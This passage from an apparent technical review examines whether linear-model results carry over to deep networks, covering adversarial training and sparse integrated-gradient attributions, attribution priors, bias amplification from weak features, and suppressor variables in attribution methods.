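The penalty is also a proxy for what most people would mean by a stable explanation. A more natural measure would compare the attributions of the prediction at x and at z, both computed from the usual baseline. Chalasani and colleagues instead used a single attribution of the loss between x and z, arguing informally that the two measures should be similar.

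### Results in deep networks

Chalasani and colleagues trained logistic regressions on two tabular datasets, one on mushrooms and one on emails (Spambase), and convolutional networks on three small-image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained one model normally, one adversarially and one with L1 regularization. The table gives the increase in the average Gini index of the IG attributions and the loss of accuracy, both relative to normal training.

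| Dataset | Model | Gini gain, adversarial | Gini gain, L1 | Accuracy lost, adversarial | Accuracy lost, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deep network | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deep network | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep network | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

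In the logistic regressions, adversarial training and L1 regularization were about equally effective at making attributions sparse, as the theory suggests. On Spambase, L1 regularization was arguably better, because it achieved nearly the same gain in sparsity with a much smaller loss of accuracy. In the deep networks, the gain from adversarial training was roughly 4 to 15 times the gain from L1 regularization.

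The linear-model results transferred only partly to deep networks. Adversarial training made attributions sparser there too, although the theorem doesn't cover deep networks. But the link from sparse weights to sparse attributions, which is exact in a one-layer model, was much weaker.

The effect isn't peculiar to IG. With DeepSHAP, a method based on DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values, adversarial training gained 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST, against 0.007 and 0.003 for L1 regularization. (The DeepSHAP software didn't work well with the CIFAR-10 network.)

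The comparison at a single setting is a little unfair to L1 regularization on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, because the L1 models lost less accuracy and a stronger penalty might have made them sparser. But when Chalasani and colleagues varied the strength of both methods, adversarial training still offered the better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. They show how the gains vary between images but don't report how they vary between training runs. All three image networks are small by current standards, and the CIFAR-10 result used a very weak adversary, with ε = 1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

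### Why the weight penalty loses its effect

In a deep network, a feature's path-averaged gradient combines weights from every layer, so sparse weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for sparse attributions. Suppose a network has 100 features and 100 hidden units, each hidden unit takes one distinct feature as input, and the output is the sum of the units. Only 1% of the first layer's possible connections have nonzero weights, but every feature can contribute to the output. In a second network, two hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output is their sum, 2x₁. The attribution of x₂ is always zero, although no weight in the network is zero.

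Convolutional networks make the first problem worse. They slide the same small filter across the whole image, so each first-layer weight applies to almost every pixel. Setting one of these weights to zero doesn't disconnect any pixel from the output.

Adversarial training, by contrast, depends only on how the loss responds to changes in the input. For small ε and any network with a smooth loss,

adversarial loss ≈ loss + ε × ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the input‖₁

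In a one-layer model, the input gradient is a multiple of w, so adversarial training is nearly an L1 penalty on the weights. In a deep network, it is an L1 penalty on the input gradient, whatever the weights are. The input gradient plays the role of regression coefficients in a network, at least locally, so adversarial training is arguably a closer counterpart of the lasso than an L1 penalty on the weights is.

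But the penalty applies to the gradient at the training examples, whereas IG averages the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. An average of sparse gradients needn't be sparse. For example, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (4, 2), the gradient of f(x) = min(x₁, x₂ + 1) is (1, 0) on the first half of the line and (0, 1) on the second. The gradient is sparse at almost every point, but its average is (½, ½), so both features get nonzero attributions, 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

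### A proof for two-layer networks

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) make the gradient argument rigorous for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. (A saliency map displays attributions or gradients as an image.) They study the best network for a given amount of data and a given width, then let the data and width grow without limit while ε and the weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) shrink to zero at matched rates.

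In the limit, they prove, the networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. If several classifiers achieve it, the limit is one that minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data + α × (a measure of the function's complexity)

where α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to ε. For a linear classifier, this reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of the weight vector. It closely resembles the elastic net, a standard regression penalty that combines the lasso with a penalty on squared weights.

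This is probably the closest thing so far to a theorem that extends the lasso's effect to networks. However, the training objective is a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual one only for particular loss functions. The proof assumes that training comes very close to the best possible network, and it doesn't cover deeper networks. The result is also about plain gradients, and Lunk and colleagues leave integrated gradients to future work.

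The experiments go beyond the theorem to ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 (five training runs per setting) and existing ResNet50 models on ImageNet. Adversarial training reduced the L1 norm of the gradients and increased the proportion of gradient entries below fixed thresholds. Dividing every entry by ten would have the same effect, so neither measure alone shows that the gradients became sparser. But Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall scale, also rose as ε increased. On CIFAR-10, even a small ε gave sparser gradients than normal training, with about the same accuracy.

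Another experiment used an adversary that limits the total length of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. This corresponds to penalizing the length of the gradient, which shrinks large entries more than small ones, much as ridge regression does with coefficients. Neither this adversary nor extra weight decay made the gradients sparser. Ridge regression likewise doesn't make coefficients sparse, while the lasso does, so this control supports the proposed explanation better than the main result does.

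### Replications and their costs

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) repeated the comparison between ordinary and adversarial training. For each dataset, they measured the Gini index of IG attributions on 1,000 test images that every model classified correctly. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten easy classes.

| Dataset | Gini, ordinary | Gini, adversarial | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial |
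|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.77 | 0.83 | 89.9% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 90.9% | 80.5% |
| ImageNette | 0.63 | 0.66 | 96.3% | 70.8% |

The gains are close to those from 2020, but the networks lost far more accuracy. The loss on CIFAR-10 is probably due to the size of ε, which was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 grey levels instead of one. The loss on ImageNette is harder to explain, because ε there was only one grey level. The training setup may be part of the cause, because each step of the search for the worst alteration was twice the maximum permitted change.

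The largest increase in sparseness is in *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023). On CIFAR-100, adversarial training raised the index for IG from 0.611 to 0.672, an increase similar to those in other studies. On ImageNet-100, it raised the index from 0.633 to 0.936. If the attribution were divided equally among some of the pixels and the rest had none, these values would correspond to 37% and 6% of the pixels. When computed over regions of the image instead of single pixels, the index rose only from 0.285 to 0.382, which suggests that the pixels with most of the attribution were scattered across the image.

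As its title indicates, the 2023 paper treats this concentration as a fault to correct. A classifier that relies on a few pixels may fail when something covers them. A mild version of the paper's fix lowered the ImageNet-100 figure to 0.829. A sparse explanation is easier to read, but the model it describes may not use all the useful evidence.

The link between adversarial training and stable explanations carried over only partly to deep networks. In experiments by Bhusal and colleagues, random noise changed the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks less than those of ordinary ones. They also measured the change in an explanation relative to the change in the network's output scores. By this measure, adversarial training made IG less stable on all three datasets. The ratio (lower is better) rose from 7.26 to 9.19 on Fashion-MNIST, from 4.25 to 4.48 on CIFAR-10, and only slightly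 on ImageNette. This may be partly because adversarial training makes the outputs change less, which reduces the denominator.

Blurring the network's internal activations during adversarial training recovered some of this stability and kept nearly all the sparseness. Bhusal and colleagues then showed saliency maps, made with plain gradients rather than IG, to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I trust the model's classification" was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with blurring added. These ratings are a little worrying, because the students placed the least trust in the ordinary networks, which were the most accurate.

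### Penalising the attributions directly

If a penalty on the weights doesn't reliably make attributions sparse, the obvious alternative is to penalise the attributions. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) call such a penalty an attribution prior, in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. The network minimises

training loss + λ × (a penalty computed from the attributions)

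With ordinary IG this is slow, because each attribution needs many gradients and training has to recompute the attributions at every step. Erion and colleagues therefore use expected gradients, which is IG averaged over baselines drawn from the training data. A single random estimate for feature i takes a random training example x′ and a random position t between 0 and 1, and computes

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′))

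Each estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out over many training steps, and one estimate per example was enough. The exact attributions sum to the output at x minus the average output over the data. The method doesn't require choosing a single baseline, and black pixels can receive nonzero attributions.

In a linear model, expected gradients gives feature i the contribution wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's mean. The average absolute contribution over the data is |wᵢ| times the average distance of the feature from its mean. An L1 penalty on these averages is therefore a lasso that penalises each coefficient in proportion to how much its feature varies. The same penalty can be applied to any differentiable network, so the lasso's objective transfers to deep networks, but whether its benefits also transfer has to be tested by experiment.

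Erion and colleagues tested this on a health survey of 13,000 people, using 118 features to predict whether each person would be alive ten years later. They trained small networks on random samples of 100 people, repeated this 200 times, and tuned the strength of each penalty on another 100 people. Their preferred penalty rewards a high Gini index of the average absolute attributions. This encourages the network to rely on a few features across the whole dataset, whereas Chalasani and colleagues measured sparseness separately for each input.

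Networks trained with the Gini penalty predicted more accurately than those trained with any previously published method in the comparison, including L1 penalties on the weights and on the gradients. The p-values were all below 0.0001, but the 200 test sets were nearly identical, so these values only describe variation between training samples from this one survey. The networks trained with the Gini penalty also had the sparsest attributions, but this is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy because the penalty optimises the same index that the comparison used to measure sparsity.

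An L1 penalty on the attributions, the direct counterpart of the lasso, gave significantly less accurate predictions than the Gini penalty. This gap was more consistent (a t-statistic of 11.5) than the gap for an ordinary L1 penalty on all the weights (4.3). Completeness may explain this. The absolute attributions for an input must sum to at least the distance between its output and the average output, so a network can always reduce the L1 penalty by making every prediction less extreme. The lasso shrinks predictions too, but the Gini index ignores overall scale, so shrinking predictions doesn't by itself reduce the Gini penalty.

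A Gini penalty on plain gradients made the networks sparser, but their predictions were less accurate than with the same penalty on expected gradients. This further supports averaging gradients along a path.

Other attribution priors encourage different properties, sometimes with serious drawbacks. On CIFAR-10, a prior that encourages neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions more than doubled accuracy on very noisy images but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 93% to 85%. When Erion and colleagues limited the drop in clean-image accuracy to about one percentage point, the gain in robustness was small, and a similar penalty on plain gradients did about as well.

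Another experiment used gene activity to predict how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs. Its prior favoured similar attributions for genes that interact biologically. This is nearly the opposite of sparsity, because it spreads attribution across related genes instead of concentrating it on one gene from each group. Over ten training runs, the prior significantly improved R² on new patients. Replacing the network of gene interactions with a random one removed the benefit, so the improvement came from the information about which genes are related.

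## Does the linear account of bias amplification hold in deep networks?

A classifier amplifies bias when it predicts a class more often than the class occurs. If half of the test images show birds and the classifier labels 55% of all the images as birds, its bias is 5 percentage points. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) traced part of this effect in logistic regression to features that gradient descent weights too heavily. They then applied a remedy based on that idea to the last layer of two deep networks, which removed most of the bias from both. But there is little evidence that the bias had the same cause as in the linear models.

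### Bias in an optimal classifier

Some bias is unavoidable. If 75% of examples belong to class 1 and the features carry almost no information, the most accurate classifier predicts class 1 every time. Its bias is 25 points, and any correction would reduce accuracy.

Leino and colleagues derive the optimal classifier's exact bias for Gaussian features that are independent within each class and have the same variances in both. This bias depends only on how common each class is and on the distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations. At a distance of ½, with 75% of examples in class 1, the optimal classifier predicts class 1 about 99% of the time. If the classes are equally common, its bias is zero at any distance, so if a trained classifier consistently favors one class, the cause must be training.

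### How weak features can tilt predictions

To study that tilt, Leino and colleagues simulated data with two equally common classes. Each class had one strong feature, which averaged 1 higher in that class than in the other. Many weak features also averaged 1 higher in class 1, but their variance was larger. The optimal weight for a feature is the gap between its class averages divided by its variance, so the strong features should get weights of 1 and −1, and a weak feature with a variance of 10 should get 0.1.

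They fitted logistic regressions by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example or small batch, using 100 to 1,000 training examples. On average over 100 runs, the weak features' weights were too large and the models predicted class 1 too often. Both errors shrank with more data. Several other loss functions gave similar results, but when the logistic regression was fitted with L-BFGS, another optimiser, the bias was smaller and appeared in fewer cases. These simulations do not prove that gradient descent always overestimates weak features.

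The first training step may explain this. When the weights start at zero, this step changes each one in proportion to the gap between class averages, which is the same size for strong and weak features. The variance, which should make the weak features' weights ten times smaller, only has an effect in later steps.

Large weights don't tilt predictions by themselves, though. The model's constant also has to be wrong. Suppose there are 100 weak features with a variance of 10:

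| Weight of each weak feature | Constant | Predictions of class 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (optimal) | −5 (optimal) | 50% | 95.8% |
| 0.15 | −5 | 55% | 93.7% |
| 0.15 | −7.5 | 50% | 95.7% |

In the last row, the weak weights are still 50% too large, but a lower constant removes the bias and recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. For data like these, the bias is zero with any weights if the constant puts the threshold midway between the two classes' average scores.

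Gradient descent doesn't do this at first. The classes are equally common, so the first step leaves the constant at zero on average, while the new weights already raise the average score. Subtracting each feature's mean before training would prevent the problem, because the two classes would then be mirror images of each other and the expected bias would be zero however many weak features there were.

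### The last layer as a linear model

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a constant plus a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. A two-class network with its earlier layers held fixed is therefore a logistic regression on learned features. The same coefficient vector applies to every image, which removes a major obstacle to transferring results from linear models.

The simulation's other assumptions are less likely to hold. A network's features change during training along with the last layer's weights, and they needn't be Gaussian or independent. But networks may be especially prone to the linear mechanism because ReLU units never output negative values, so their features don't have a mean of zero.

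Leino and colleagues identified weak features using a measure called influence, from *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018). The influence of an internal unit is the gradient of the network's output with respect to that unit's activation, averaged over a chosen distribution of inputs, such as all images of one class.

Unlike IG on the input pixels, influence doesn't use a baseline path when the distribution consists of real images. It also doesn't multiply by the change in each feature, so it corresponds to a coefficient rather than a contribution. Influences don't generally add up to the change in output, and Leino, Sen and colleagues reject the requirement that such measures do so, which is known as completeness.

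In the last layer, the gradient of the score is the same for every image, so averaging it makes no difference and a feature's influence is its weight. If the output is a probability, every weight is multiplied by the same positive number, which doesn't change the ranking. The ranking therefore ignores the size of the activations, so a feature that contributes a lot to the score can still count as weak.

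### Two remedies

The first remedy equalizes the number of features pointing to each class. It removes the least influential features from the side with more, and adjusts the constant to compensate.

The second keeps only the features with the most positive and most negative influence. A grid search sets how many of each to keep, minimising bias without lowering accuracy on the training data.

Leino and colleagues tried both methods on a network that distinguished birds from frogs in CIFAR-10 and on another that predicted the label "attractive" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They also tried them on logistic regressions, including one on synthetic data with 1,000 weak features pointing to the same class.

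| Measure | CIFAR-10 network | CelebA network | Synthetic data, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features pointing to class 1 | 52.0% | 50.2% | 99.9% |
| Bias, original | 1.8% | 7.7% | 24.1% |
| Bias, balanced features | 1.7% | 7.7% | 17.2% |
| Bias, most influential features only | 0.4% | 0.2% | 23.6% |
| Accuracy, original | 93.0% | 79.6% | 74.9% |
| Accuracy, balanced features | 93.1% | 79.6% | 77.9% |
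| Accuracy, most influential features only | 94.0% | 79.9% | 74.8% |

Keeping only the most influential features nearly eliminated the bias in both networks and slightly improved accuracy. The classes were almost equally common in both tasks (50.0% and 50.4%), so this bias was probably avoidable. For Gaussian data with CelebA's class frequencies and a similar accuracy, the optimal classifier's bias would be only about 0.1 points.

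The paper averages its logistic regression results over 20 training runs but reports no repeated runs for the networks. It also doesn't make clear whether the grid search measured bias on the training or test images. If it used the test images, the remaining bias would look smaller than it was.

### Did weak features cause the networks' bias?

The CelebA network had the larger bias but almost no imbalance in its features. Of the 4,096 features in the relevant layer, 50.2% pointed to one class, only about 16 more than pointed to the other. Balancing the counts had no effect on the bias, as one would expect if the imbalance wasn't the cause. The total weight of the features could still differ greatly between the two classes, but the paper doesn't report the totals.

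The synthetic data are also a problem for the linear explanation. They were the only data designed to contain the mechanism, yet keeping the most influential features, which worked so well on the networks, reduced the bias only from 24.1% to 23.6%. L1 regularization reduced it to 5.7%, although it also lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. If keeping the most influential features reduces bias, that therefore isn't a reliable sign that overestimated weak features caused it.

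Deleting features can also remove bias more simply, by shifting the average score much as moving the threshold would. Each deleted feature changes the average score by its weight times its average activation. Leino and colleagues don't describe adjusting the constant when they delete features, and the grid search looks for the deletion that leaves the least bias. In the example with 100 weak features, suppose all the weights are optimal but the constant is −4 instead of −5. The model then predicts class 1 for 52.6% of examples. Deleting 20 correctly weighted features brings this back to 50%, but accuracy falls from 95.2% to 94.3%.

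The same kind of deletion can make a network predict a class more often. In the influence paper, a VGG16 network recognised only 14% of ImageNet's chainsaw images. Keeping just the units most influential for that class raised the figure to 71% with no false positives, so the network predicted "chainsaw" about five times as often.

The accuracy gains allow a rough check of whether moving the threshold would have been enough. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold to remove the CelebA network's bias would raise accuracy by about 0.9 points, more than the 0.3 points that Leino and colleagues observed. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 0.2 points, but the observed gain was 1.0. Some of the features deleted there may have been harmful, although one point is only 20 of the 2,000 test images.

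Leino and colleagues call the network results "somewhat surprising" because simple linear classifiers had inspired the remedies. Linear theory suggested a remedy that worked on two image tasks, but this success doesn't show that the linear mechanism operates in either network.

### Later evidence

Later research has mostly examined other causes or used other definitions of bias amplification. The closest measurements are in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023), which also used CelebA. On average, its networks predicted the rarer value of an attribute 90% as often as it occurred. For "oval face" the figure was 84% when one network learned all 40 attributes, but 52% when a network learned that attribute alone. Most CelebA attributes are far from balanced, so part of this underprediction may be unavoidable. Iofinova and colleagues recalibrated decision thresholds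 as one way to reduce bias, which fits the suspicion that correcting the threshold can remove much of the bias.

Deep networks don't always over-predict the more common label. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) changed the labels of 30% of the cats in a training set from "animal" to "object", then trained networks until they made no errors on that set. The networks labelled roughly 30% of new cats as objects, whereas an optimal classifier would have called every cat an animal. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that such networks generally reproduce the label frequencies in their training data. If so, they should show little bias even where an optimal classifier would show a lot.

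Other studies define bias through groups, such as a classifier's tendency to associate women with cooking more strongly than its training data do. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*) inverted the colours of some images so that inversion was correlated with the class. Amplification of that correlation was strongest early in training. When they swapped the roles of class and inversion, the networks weakened the correlation early in training instead. This suggests that networks first learn whatever is easiest to recognise, which is nearly the reverse of relying too much on weak features. Amplification also fell when the training set was very small, whereas bias grew with less data in Leino and colleagues' simulation. The two studies measure bias differently, so these results don't directly contradict each other.

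Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, attribute amplification to rare groups instead of weak features. They prove, for smooth losses that meet certain conditions, that a solution fitted to all the data lies close to one that ignores the minority. In an experiment with a minority of about 3%, a ResNet18 network starting from the majority-only solution needed 469 passes through the data to reach the full-data solution, although its parameters changed by only 0.6%. The theorem covers nonlinear models, but it doesn't account for a bias between two equally common classes. Bachoc and colleagues consider a general theory of bias amplification largely an open problem.

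Linear theory has correctly predicted a network's behavior in at least one other case. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derive exact formulas for the gap in test error between two groups under ridge regression, and compare the gap for one shared model with the gap between separate models for each group. When one group's labels are noisier, the theory predicts a smaller gap for the shared model. A convolutional network showed the same pattern on red and green digits with 5% and 25% of their labels flipped. But Subramonian and colleagues caution that some mechanisms could differ in nonlinear networks.

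Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) prove in *Initial Guessing Bias* that design choices such as activation functions, max-pooling and depth can lead an untrained network to assign every input to the same class. Overestimated weights can't cause this, because the network hasn't learned any weights yet.

Removing parts of a trained network remains a promising remedy. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) delete whole neurons or filters without retraining the rest, and report that the remaining network relies less on misleading attributes. They choose what to delete by training a mask on images labelled with the misleading attribute. Deletion can therefore reduce bias, in their sense of the word, without looking for weak features or assuming anything about them.

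A direct test of the linear explanation would take fairly little compute. A researcher could freeze the earlier layers and refit the last layer on a large set of new images, running an optimiser such as L-BFGS to convergence. If the bias disappeared and the weak features' weights shrank, that would support Leino and colleagues' explanation. If the bias disappeared but those weights hardly changed, the constant probably caused it. If the bias remained, the cause probably lies in the learned features. None of these later studies reports such a test.

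## Do the known pitfalls of reading regression coefficients affect integrated gradients?

Regression coefficients are easy to misread. A feature can have a large coefficient without any association with the target, and when features are correlated, a small change in the fitting method can move weight from one to another. For a linear model, integrated gradients multiplies each coefficient by the feature's change from the baseline, so it has both problems, and they also occur with deep networks.

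The first problem arises with suppressor variables, like the one that adversarial training keeps. Let the features again be x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n, where z is the target and n is independent noise. Then x₁ − x₂ predicts z exactly. When z = 1 and n = 2, the input is (3, 2), and IG with a zero baseline gives contributions of 3 and −2. These add up to the correct prediction, 1, but x₂ gets a contribution of −2 even though it is pure noise.

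*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical version. A physiological marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a non-zero coefficient. A clinician who sees this coefficient may wrongly conclude that sex is associated with the disease.

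### Weights and activation patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues analysed this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A model's weights describe how to extract a signal from the measurements, but a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where the signal comes from. A sensor may have a large weight only because it picks up noise that the model subtracts from another sensor's reading.

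Their remedy is to convert the weights into an activation pattern, which describes how much each measurement changes with the signal. For a model with one output ŷ, the pattern is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

In the example, ŷ = z. The covariance of x₁ with z is Var(z), and x₂ has zero covariance with z, so the weights (1, −1) become the pattern (1, 0). Neuroscientists still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity and keeps only the absolute values because the signs can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled.

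For least squares, the pattern contains surprisingly little about the model. By the normal equations, Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) equals Cov(xⱼ, y), and anyone could calculate that without fitting a regression. (Multiplying it by the weight gives the feature's share of explained variance.)

### Why the counterexample applies to deep networks

A ReLU network can compute x₁ − x₂ as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). IG depends only on the function a network computes, so it gives this network the same contributions, 3 and −2. One linear example therefore refutes the claim that, in every network, a feature with a non-zero attribution is associated with the target.

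A theorem about linear models may fail for networks in general, because linear functions are a small part of what networks can compute. A linear counterexample is still enough to disprove a claim about all networks, since networks can compute linear functions.

If z and n are both Gaussian, every pair of feature values is possible, so any continuous function that always predicts z correctly must equal x₁ − x₂ everywhere. All perfectly accurate networks therefore have the same attributions, so changing the architecture or training time would not avoid the problem.

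A counterexample can't show how often trained networks rely on suppressors or how much attribution the suppressors receive, because both depend on real data and training.

### How much credit does a suppressor get?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive formulas for many explanation methods in a slightly more general problem. The class z is +1 or −1, x₁ is z plus noise with standard deviation s₁, and x₂ is noise with standard deviation s₂. The two noises have correlation c. The optimal classifier is linear, with weights in the ratio 1 to −cs₁/s₂.

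The paper's printed formula for IG contains the squares of the feature values, which don't follow from the definition of IG. The classifier's score is linear, so IG gives feature j the usual contribution, wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ).

For weights of (1, −1) and the input (3, 2), the printed formula gives 4.5 and −2, which add up to 2.5 instead of 1. The main conclusion still holds after the correction, because IG does generally credit the suppressor when c isn't zero. But the paper is wrong that the only exception is using the input itself as the baseline. The suppressor gets no credit whenever the baseline has the same value of x₂ as the input.

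The correction also changes how bad the problem looks. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues give an example with c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, in which the suppressor's weight is about twice that of the informative feature. With a zero baseline, the order reverses because x₂ varies much less than x₁: the contributions have standard deviations of about 0.62 for x₁ and 0.35 for x₂. In general, a suppressor's relative weight can be arbitrarily large in this problem, but the ratio of its contribution's standard deviation to the other feature's is |c|s₁/√(1 + s₁²), which is always below 1. The suppressor can still dominate individual predictions. In the first example, when z = 1 and n = −0.9, the contributions are 0.1 for x₁ and 0.9 for the suppressor.

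Deletion tests, which remove highly ranked features, don't expose the mistake. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues show that removing x₂ increases the classifier's error, so x₂ would appear important in such a test. Several comparisons between IG and its variants rely on these tests.

The methods that give the suppressor a score of exactly zero, such as activation patterns, all use the training data as well as the model. But using the data doesn't guarantee a zero score, since a version of the Shapley value that accounts for correlations between features still gives x₂ a nonzero score, which depends on x₁.

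The benchmark by Wilming, Budding and colleagues tests the same idea on synthetic images, using logistic regression and a one-layer network. Each image combines a class-dependent pattern, a distractor pattern unrelated to the class, and random noise. Most of the methods they tested couldn't separate the informative pixels from the suppressors. They didn't test IG, but they did test LRP, whose basic form gives the same contributions as IG in a linear model with a zero baseline.

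### Correcting the weights layer by layer

In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (2017), Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues argue that an explanation method for deep networks should at least work on linear models. They split each input into a signal and a distractor. In the first example, the input (3, 2) is the signal (1, 0) plus the distractor (2, 2). The distractor largely determines the direction of the weights, because the weights have to cancel it. If x₂ recorded the noise at double strength, the best weights would change from (1, −1) to (1, −½), even though the signal would be the same.

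The attribution they want multiplies the weights by the signal alone, which gives 1 and 0. IG gives the same answer if the baseline is the distractor, (2, 2), so the problem with IG in this example is arguably its baseline. But the right baseline is different for every input, and finding it requires the activation pattern, which comes from the data.

For deep networks, Kindermans and colleagues estimate a pattern for every neuron from the training images. They then pass the output backwards through the network as if calculating a gradient, but with other values in place of each neuron's weights. PatternNet uses the pattern, which produces an image of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution uses the product of the weights and the pattern, which produces contributions. For ReLU neurons, both methods use a separate pattern for inputs that activate the neuron, because the weights only have to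 cancel noise on those inputs.

The correction is exact for one linear neuron but can fail with two linear layers. Suppose z has variance 1, n has variance 4, and a network computes x₁ − x₂ in two steps:

1. The hidden units are h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 2x₂, and the output is h₁ − h₂.
2. The pattern at the output is (1, 0), because h₂ contains only noise. All the credit therefore goes to h₁.
3. Since h₁ = z + 2n, its covariances with x₁ and x₂ are 9 and 8, and its variance is 17. Its pattern is (9/17, 8/17).

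For an output of 1, both methods attribute about 0.53 to x₁ and about 0.47 to x₂, so the suppressor gets nearly half the credit even though the network computes the same function as before. Each neuron's pattern separates signal from noise for that neuron's own output, and h₁'s output is mostly noise that the next layer removes.

In tests on VGG-16, Kindermans and colleagues measured how much information about each neuron's output remained in its inputs after they subtracted the estimated signal. In the higher layers, estimating the signal from the direction of the weights worked hardly better than using a random direction. This suggests that noise cancellation is common inside trained networks, though it doesn't show how much this cancellation affects pixel attributions. The estimated patterns did much better, partly because the formula chooses them to leave no correlation behind.

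They also replaced image patches with their average colour, in order of attribution, and recorded how fast the predicted class's probability fell. Using the ordinary linear pattern at every neuron worked worse than multiplying the input by the gradient. Using separate patterns for active neurons worked best by a large margin. On this test, repeating the linear solution throughout the network was not enough, though a deletion test can itself favour methods that give suppressors high attribution.

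### Suppressors in non-linear image tasks

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested sixteen methods, including IG with a zero baseline, on images in which the correct pixels are known. Each 64-by-64 image contains one or two shapes made of four blocks, like the pieces in Tetris, on a background unrelated to the class. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** a T near the top left indicates one class, and an L near the bottom right indicates the other.
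- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background instead of being added to it.
- **Rigid:** the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- **XOR:** both shapes appear, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether their signs match.

The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs. Smoothing turns pixels outside a shape into suppressors, because a network can use them to estimate and subtract the noise inside the shape. For each combination of task and background, Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images and trained each suitable type of model five times. The table compares the two noise backgrounds for the convolutional network. The shape's strength is a setting between 0 and 1.

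| Task | Strength, independent noise | Strength, smoothed noise | Accuracy, independent noise | Accuracy, smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 | 0.02 | 90.1% | 99.9% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 0.04 | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Rigid | 0.575 | 0.375 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| XOR | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

In the linear task, accuracy was higher with smoothed noise even though the shapes were fainter. The networks were probably subtracting noise, as the theory predicts.

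Clark and colleagues measured the fraction of total absolute attribution that fell on the shapes and how far the attribution would have to move to match them. In most cases, both scores were worse with smoothed noise. The difference in the first score was largest in the rigid task. Most methods scored similarly within each setting, so the problem wasn't specific to IG. With smoothed noise, a simple edge-detection filter that ignores the network outscored nearly every method on the rigid and XOR tasks.

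Suppression may not explain the whole drop. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes to reach a minimum accuracy, so the shapes were also fainter against smoothed noise in three of the four tasks. They kept the strength constant only in the XOR task.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but not on most of the non-linear ones. They were best on XOR, which suits them because every image contains both shapes and they tend to reproduce both. Clark and colleagues left out the two methods' results for convolutional networks on XOR because of training problems in the software the methods required.

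*Feature salience* (2026) also finds that explanations resemble edge detection. It compared networks trained on images with translucent watermarks, which were either a clue to the class or irrelevant noise, with networks trained without watermarks. A structure's attribution depended more on its visual prominence than on whether the network had learned to associate it with the class. Watermarks also received much less attribution when smaller numbers represented brighter pixels.

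With a zero baseline, IG can give a pixel a different attribution when its brightness is stored in reverse, even though the model's predictions stay the same. If a linear model gives a pixel a weight of 2 and its brightness is 0.9, the pixel contributes 1.8. If the file stores brightness in reverse, the value is 0.1, and the model that makes the same predictions has a weight of −2, so the pixel contributes −0.2.

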